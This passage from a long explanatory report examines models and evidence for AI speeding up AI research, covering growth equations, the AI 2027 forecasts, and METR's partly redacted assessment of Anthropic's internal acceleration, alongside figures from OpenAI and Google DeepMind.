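Two feedback loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together. Suppose that doubling the quality of software multiplies the speed of software progress by 2^0.6 and the speed of hardware progress by 2^0.5, and that doubling the quality of hardware multiplies the speed of hardware progress by 2^0.6 and the speed of software progress by 2^0.5. If only software doubles, its growth rate falls, because it is twice as good but improves only about 1.5 times as fast in absolute terms.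 If both double, each improves 2^1.1, or about 2.14, times as fast, which is more than double, so both growth rates rise.

To handle any number of loops, Davidson and colleagues put the strengths of all the connections in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system feeds back on itself. Growth accelerates when this number is above 1, and in the example it is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. They find that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle lead to explosive growth, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

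The combined result makes AI progress more likely to accelerate than the software loop alone would suggest, but the acceleration may not be sudden. A company can start using a better training method within days, while a new chip design requires years of manufacturing and construction, and turning money into data centres also takes time. If r for software is slightly below 1, progress could therefore slow at first and speed up years later, when more and better chips arrive.

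### What better researchers would change

All these models describe software quality with a single number and take their estimates from research at or below the human level. The amount of research rises smoothly with that number, and this relationship does not change when AI surpasses the best human researchers. The models therefore do not test the argument that passing human level would give access to a stock of untried improvements.

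The basic equation also treats an increase in researchers' ability as an increase in their number. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the models' results as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful than adding researchers.

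Tadepalli's own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a chip produces on those tasks. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the work that people still have to do limits progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of AI researchers must cover more and more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and the lower figure determines whether progress accelerates.

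Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the inputs are so uncertain. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than all the other inputs together. But in his model people can do every research task and AI only takes over a growing share of them, so the model leaves out improvements that people could never find.

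Suppose that each doubling of software quality is worth q doublings in the number of researchers, so that E is proportional to A^q. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(qλ−β), and growth accelerates if q·r > 1. The value of q is 1 if better software only allows more copies to run, but it can be higher if the software also makes each copy a better researcher, which has the same effect on this condition as raising r.

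| r for extra copies alone | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

If q is 2, progress that would have faded with an r of 0.7 accelerates instead. Davidson and Houlden's first adjustment, from 1.4 to 2.8, applies this factor. They chose 2 as a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the rest of their calculation unchanged, 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0 and 2.5 gives about 1.5. Their median forecast of acceleration therefore depends on q, for which they had little evidence, and none from researchers better than people.

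The value of q could also be below 1. An improvement in training efficiency may make AI better at recalling facts or writing code without making it much better at choosing experiments. Ho and Whitfill note that nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth two ordinary researchers or far more.

Passing human level could also raise the pace of progress once without changing r. In the apple-picking model, if people have already found 90% of the improvements within human reach, those not yet found are ten times as common beyond it. If this made each unit of research effort ten times as productive, and r were 0.8 as in the fading example, the first doubling of efficiency would take about two weeks instead of 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 15% longer than the one before. After 17 doublings and about 29 months, progress would be nearly back to its old pace,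 which would have produced only six doublings in the same time. If software had that much room left, AI would become about 130,000 times as efficient without self-sustaining acceleration.

A third possibility is that β itself changes beyond human level. Every existing estimate of β comes from improvements that were within human reach. If improvements beyond that level got harder only half as quickly as before, r would double from 0.8 to 1.6, and progress would keep accelerating after the initial burst. If they got harder twice as quickly, r would fall to 0.4 and the burst would soon end.

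## Could better judgement make up for limited experiments and time?

Even a very good idea for a new training method needs testing, which takes chips and time. Some growth models, including Tadepalli's, leave this out. If AI multiplied the research workforce while the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run far fewer experiments. Progress could still speed up if researchers with better judgement learned more from each experiment.

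### Whether researchers can replace chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to research labour L and experiment compute K, which together produce research effort:

effort = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute, and when σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for limited compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. In the table, both inputs have equal weight and compute stays fixed while the workforce grows.

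| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on σ. When σ is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, only has to exceed 1. When σ is 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. When σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion.

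The estimate of σ comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are good substitutes. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in research compute per employee, so the estimate of σ was 2.58.

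But frontier models also grew much larger, so an experiment at a tenth of their size needs far more computing power than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. That suggests they could not replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

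The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices another way.

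Much depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of frontier scale are reliable, a company can run 1,000 of them for the price of one full-size test. These small tests still get more expensive as frontier models grow, unless researchers keep getting better at predicting from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. But improvements whose benefits depend on scale are harder to spot that way.

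Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally able. Even if σ were zero, meaning that a larger workforce could not replace experiments, better researchers might still choose more useful experiments.

### What better judgement can save

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes AI research as hit-and-miss, with some people at the big laboratories notably better than others at picking experiments that work. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments. If 1 idea in 50 succeeds, it gets two improvements. If better judgement raises the success rate to 1 in 10, it gets ten from the same chips. Once every idea succeeds, it gets 100, and better judgement can't raise the number further.

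It could still find larger improvements. The next table shows the total gain in efficiency if the improvements multiply together.

| Success rate | Improvements from 100 experiments | Total gain at 1% each | Total gain at 3% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2 | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.10 times | 1.34 times |
| Every idea | 100 | 2.7 times | 19 times |

The bottom row is possible only if 100 separate improvements exist, and better judgement cannot make up for a shortage of them. A perfect success rate is also unrealistic, because researchers learn what to try next from failed experiments, and they would need to know those lessons in advance to avoid every failure.

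### How well AI predicts what will work

AI systems can already predict some results without running the experiment. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models to predict, from descriptions of both, which had won on more benchmarks. GPT-4.1, after training on 6,000 pairs and with access to a search of older papers, chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 pairs that each included a newer idea. Without this training, leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could search the same papers.

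Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language research. On 45 pairs from their field, the system was right 64.4% of the time and a majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, a difference of only seven pairs. Counting only the specialist who did best on each topic raises the human score to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The specialists spent about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than people spend choosing their own projects. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some written by AI, so it was not just remembering results.

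Even imperfect predictions could save many experiments. Suppose the system could judge single ideas as accurately as it compares pairs, and that 1 idea in 50 works. If the company tests only the ideas that the system approves, the success rate at 77% accuracy is:

0.77 × 0.02 ÷ (0.77 × 0.02 + 0.23 × 0.98) ≈ 0.064

That is about 1 in 16, a threefold improvement. At 64.4% accuracy it would be 1 in 28, and reaching 1 in 10 would take about 84% accuracy. Screening helps only if there are many ideas to screen, but AI can easily supply them. The calculation may be too optimistic, because both methods in each pair had already been good enough to appear in a paper. Choosing between two written ideas also doesn't require thinking of a better third one. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models on the same kind of comparison, using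 results from public benchmark leaderboards.

Anthropic tested a skill closer to everyday research, choosing the next step. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was told how the session had ended, judged whether each proposal was better than what the researcher did. It rated the proposal better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

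Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor decisions, so the 64% does not show that Claude had better judgement overall. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both percentages held generally, Claude would win half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of a researcher's decisions were poor. It might still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to follow it.

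### From judgement to speed in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) forecast how fast this would happen by estimating how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next on fixed hardware, and then how much AI would speed up software progress.

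| Milestone | Speed of software progress compared with people alone | Time to the next milestone, people alone | Time to the next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | | |

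These are median estimates, and the ranges are huge. For the 19 years, the 80% interval runs from 2.3 to 380.

In their terms, a "superhuman AI researcher" is only as skilled as the best human one. It is superhuman because it works 30 times as fast and a company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. The 25-fold speed-up therefore does not depend on judgement above the human best. Kokotajlo and Lifland built it up in steps:

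| Change | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast with the same chips | 7 times |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 times |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times |
| Copies share the same blind spots | 0.25 to 0.95 times |
| Combined estimate | 26 times |

The 7 comes from an estimate of how much a shortage of compute slows research. People who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their work. Six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, then extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. Had they kept the 60%, the result would have been about 14, or twice as high. The survey of five AI researchers that Davidson and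 Houlden also used led to a similar overall figure of 24. Another way of breaking down the speed-up gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

The 250-fold figure depends on judgement above the human best. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is above a company's best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight people who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best researcher instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which 3.25 times came from choosing better experiments. Doubling a gap on a logarithmic scale means squaring the ratio, and 3.25 squared is about 10.6, which is close to the tenfold step from 25 to 250.

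The step therefore assumes that better judgement keeps helping above the human range much as it does within it. Kokotajlo and Lifland believed that an AI at the limits of intelligence could do at least 1,000 times better than the best people just by choosing better experiments. They argued that returns don't seem to diminish sharply among the best researchers, and that people are probably nowhere near the limits. But if the best researchers already succeed with 1 idea in 10, avoiding every failure would make an AI only ten times better. The other factor of 100 would have to come from larger improvements or from tests that need fewer resources, so for their belief to be right, people must have missed many valuable improvements.

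### The later model

In December 2025 the same forecasters published a more cautious model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which separates coding from research judgement and lets computing power grow. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour would speed up progress in the model by only about 15 times, because experiment compute would run short. But if judgement becomes five times better in the model, the same experiments produce five times as much research.

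Whether better judgement can keep accelerating progress depends on how much judgement improves when software becomes ten times as efficient, and on how much more cumulative research the next tenfold gain requires. If judgement becomes 5 times better but the next gain takes 8 times as much research, that gain takes about 1.6 times as long as the last. If judgement became 12 times better instead, the next gain would take about a third less time than the last.

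Under the AI Futures Project's new median settings, better judgement alone does not make up for limited experiments and time. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before, whereas in AI 2027 each took about 30% less time. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 45 months under the new settings and 17 months under those of AI 2027. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of the project's simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in AI 2027.

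Most of this difference comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's judgement improves. The forecasters based that estimate on how quickly AI went from ordinary to top human performance in other fields. This is better evidence than a poll of eight people, but it doesn't show how fast judgement would improve beyond that of the best humans. According to AXRP, Lifland knew of essentially no public research on how quickly judgement improves as AI becomes more capable.

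The forecasters expect faster progress than their model predicts. Lifland raised the chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. He expected AI to speed up hardware too, and researchers to turn to work that needs fewer experiments. In the interview, published in August 2026, he gave a median of two years for the same transition and an 80th percentile of ten years. He also said some of his forecasts needed updating because AI had advanced since he made them.

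### Lambert's objections

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the AI 2027 scenario very unlikely. In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in April 2025, he argued that AI research has few clean measures of success. Agents do well at lowering a loss or raising a score, while good researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes get lucky. For example, when his group built the Tülu 3 models, a small dataset meant to teach instruction following also improved mathematics and reasoning, which nobody would have found by optimising a score for instruction following.

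Lambert added two arguments in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). The first is that extra agents soon stop helping, because they are so alike that they produce similar ideas and because people have to direct them. He thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that only some people can make good use of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. The second is that companies also need their chips for customers and competing projects, so they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power for their own experiments. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but with so much friction that progress is closer to linear than explosive.

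One reader of the Interconnects post replied that AI 2027 already allows for much of this. In its forecast, AI that only automates coding brings a fivefold speed-up, and only AI that can also do the messy parts of research brings a 25-fold one. The reader thought the speed-up from coding would be closer to threefold, but saw ways to train judgement, such as rewarding AI for insights that later improve a model or for forecasting the results of training runs. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was also already falling 9- to 40-fold a year. If AI researchers made it fall much faster, the savings would cover the cost of their experiments.

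Lambert's arguments about messy research and human direction apply most strongly to today's agents, which are still poor at choosing what to work on. They apply less to a system with better judgement than any person, since it would not need people to think of its tasks. The similarity of its copies would still be a problem, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 25 includes a large but very uncertain deduction for it. Anthropic argues instead that AI could speed up progress a great deal without ever having good judgement, because most progress comes from many small steps and rarely from a new idea like the transformer.

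*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects more broadly that the part of the work nobody speeds up limits the whole, as with the faster kernels for Gemini. This rule is known as Amdahl's law. By the scenario's own estimates, reaching superintelligence would take well over a century of work without AI's help or more computing power. If 1% of the work stayed at its old pace while the other 99% went 250 times as fast, the whole would go only about 72 times as fast. If 5% stayed at its old pace, it would go about 19 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland intended their figure of 250 to include all such delays, but they could not measure them for a kind of researcher that doesn't exist.

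### Limits of time

More chips would not remove every delay. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and researchers cannot fully test some ideas until training is finished. Chan and colleagues describe how a developer could avoid this wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or shorten it by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability. With software ten times as efficient, a model that takes 90 days to train could be trained in nine. But a developer who wanted the best possible model might use the extra efficiency to make a more capable one and still train for 90 days.

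Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. A company with enough chips could run 20 independent one-day experiments in a day, but if each depended on the result of the one before, they would take 20 days, however many researchers worked on them. Good judgement can shorten such a chain, because a researcher who correctly predicts the next few results can skip to a later experiment. The predictions have to be very accurate, though. Someone who is right 64% of the time about each result would get five in a row right only 11% of the time, compared with 77% for someone who is right 95% of the time.

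Ord studies the time between one round of improvement and the next, which he calls the generation time. It ranges from seconds for changes to an agent's scaffolding to months for pre-training and decades for a new generation of chip-making machines. The fastest rounds affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the rest improves too.

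Ord illustrates the importance of generation time with a calculation by Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI designs faster computers, which then speed up the AI that designs the next ones. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months and so on, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the doublings stop getting shorter after 45 months, and speed then grows at a steady 16-fold a year. Ord considers a similar course plausible for AI as a whole, with progress accelerating while rounds of improvement get shorter, then growing at a constant rate, and finally levelling off as it nears some limit.

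It would be hard to tell from a few measurements how far such an acceleration would go. Doubling times can shrink because rounds get shorter or because each round brings a larger gain, but only shorter rounds could lead towards the infinite growth in Solomonoff's calculation. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

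A minimum generation time limits the number of rounds in a year, but not how much each round achieves. With one round every three months, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year if each round doubled it, and 625-fold if each multiplied it by five. Better judgement could therefore speed up progress even if it never shortened a training run, as long as there were large enough improvements to find. Ord points out that progress could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human progress into each year.

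## What is observed inside AI companies, and how it compares with forecasts

Forecasts of AI-driven research depend on guesses about how much AI helps researchers and how quickly improvements get harder to find. AI companies have the best evidence on both, but they publish little of it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, study its internal data for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

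### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A small METR team did the work between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the team received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and staff numbers, and figures for agent spending. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

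METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a best estimate that AI R&D at the company is now twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR looked at how the scores of Anthropic's models rose over time and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope since:

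acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The index is now rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

The calculation treats every point as the same amount of progress. If points are easier to gain at the top of the scale than lower down, the line could steepen even if research had not sped up. The confidence interval doesn't account for that possibility, which is one reason to give more weight to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3.

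Three unreleased models influence the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, while the next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above it.

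A single jump would fit a one-off contribution from AI, while a steeper trend suggests that AI keeps contributing. The internal models fit the steeper trend better, but there are only three of them, all from one summer and autumn. The estimate also varies considerably with the method.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, including the newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
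| Range from analysing the benchmarks in different ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

The last row may reflect a slow baseline. If Anthropic had improved more slowly than its rivals until 2025 and then caught up, its own trend would steepen more than the industry's. METR lists unusually slow early growth as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. Another is that the AECI focuses on tasks with easily checked results. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so scores could rise faster without models improving as much at choosing experiments or other loosely defined work.

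METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and gains on the AECI have sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so it cannot explain the acceleration. A hiring wave, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR does not think these can explain how long it has lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

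If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times what it was before. AI therefore sped up progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. It is fairer to compare forecasts of how much AI would speed up research with 1.7 than with 2.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold back progress during the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. If true, the finding counts against the view that extra research labour is useless unless the number of experiments grows too. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had published how fast its experiment compute grew, because rapid growth could have supplied the experiments that the extra labour needed.

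### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. From the roughly 100-page report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another group might have reached a different conclusion from it.

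Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

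METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. The article also quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought the published report was "missing too much".

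An earlier disagreement shows how much the redactions can matter. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

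The factor of 2 matters because it is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

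The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so measurement alone cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. The company also had incentives in both directions, because a figure below 2 postpones its commitments, while a high one could impress investors shortly before it sold shares to the public.

### Why a twelvefold gain for a researcher can mean a twofold gain for the company

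In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months before with Claude Mythos 5. In an earlier survey, they had said about four times. All these figures are well above the doubling that METR found, but they measure something different.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) how much faster software must improve for the overall rate of AI progress to double. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, compute still contributes 0.5, so software must contribute 1.5 for the total to reach 2. Software must then improve three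 times as fast as before. If software had produced two thirds of past progress, it would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Better software in turn requires both research labour and experiment compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and multiply together, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling that pace then takes nine times as much labour. She estimates 4 to 9 times as much labour for the start of the faster period and perhaps 10 times by October, because a year of faster progress had used up easy improvements sooner than usual.

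Reversing the same steps gives the effect of a given gain in labour on overall progress. The table assumes that training compute and software each contributed half of past progress. In the last column, experiment compute has two thirds of the weight in software research, as in one of Ho and Whitfill's calculations.

| Gain in research labour | Overall pace, equal weights | Overall pace, two thirds on experiment compute |
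|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |

A fourfold gain and a twelvefold gain are therefore both compatible with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the staff's answers do little to narrow that range. Cotra finds the match between her tenfold estimate and the polls surprisingly good, but her range is wide and the polls are poor evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls very little weight, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

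The multiplication also applies only if the twelvefold gain covers the whole job. Cotra compares such a gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. If programming took up half of a researcher's week and became 12 times as fast, but reading, discussion and decisions took as long as before, the researcher would get less than twice as much done.

Even on a single task, AI can increase speed much more than value. A researcher might use AI to build a tool in one hour instead of ten, when the tool would not have been worth ten hours of work. The task is done ten times as fast, but the value of the day's work rises only slightly. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey, but warns that people find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

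In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expressed similar doubts about the report's staff survey. It criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before replacing researchers entirely.

The quantity of code is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer at Anthropic contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in the years up to 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if productivity depends equally on code and on everything else in the job, and the two multiply together, then eight times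 as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and that the code is no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If half of the new lines were useless, the amount of useful code would have risen fourfold and the same formula would give exactly 2. According to the table, doubling research labour would raise the pace of overall progress by only about a fifth. The growth in code is therefore consistent with the acceleration METR found but is not enough to establish it.

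### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that when its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them alone in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

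A year earlier, in August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and found that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). This gives some idea of how much has changed, but the figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's because it covers all of an engineer's work, while OpenAI's covers only the tasks that people chose to hand over.

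If a job consisted entirely of such tasks, and checking the agents' work and dealing with their failures took no time, a researcher would have to do only the 54% that the agents had not completed, and could get through 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as much work. The same calculation for March gives 1.3 times. The real gain could be smaller, because checking takes time and the hardest parts of research seldom come in pieces of two to four hours. On the other hand, AI also helps with tasks that it cannot finish alone, and people may have given the agents harder tasks as they improved. OpenAI did not convert the success rate into a pace of overall progress, so the rate does not confirm METR's finding, but it does show automation increasing quickly at a second company.

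Google DeepMind reported a different result in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

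A month later, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Progress may have sped up since the October report, or he may have meant all the help that AI gives, whether or not it changes the trend. The October report is better evidence because he gave no measurement.

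The contrast between Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggests that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of the pace of research. AI can write nearly all the code while people still decide what to write, review it and wait for experiments. The companies may also differ in how well they use agents and in which part of the work is slowest, and each judged its progress on its own index, which outsiders cannot inspect.

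### The public index

Epoch AI's index is public, but it includes only models that people outside the companies can test. Its top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, which was five points above the previous record and also above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days. Mythos Preview had also scored above the trend, so one or two such scores cannot by themselves establish that progress has sped up.

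For a more systematic test, Epoch AI fitted eight possible growth curves, from a straight line to faster forms, to each of four public measures of AI capability. It prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between record-breaking models with a rising line, because more frequent releases could otherwise look like faster progress. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones, but the fourth showed none.

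Companies had started to train models to reason at length by 2024, when AI still did little of their research. The acceleration that followed therefore shows that a new training method found by people can also double the pace of progress. If Anthropic made a similar advance around October 2025, the resulting speedup would look much like the start of a feedback loop. METR judged that such a breakthrough could not explain why the faster pace continued, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that judgement.

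### What forecasters had expected

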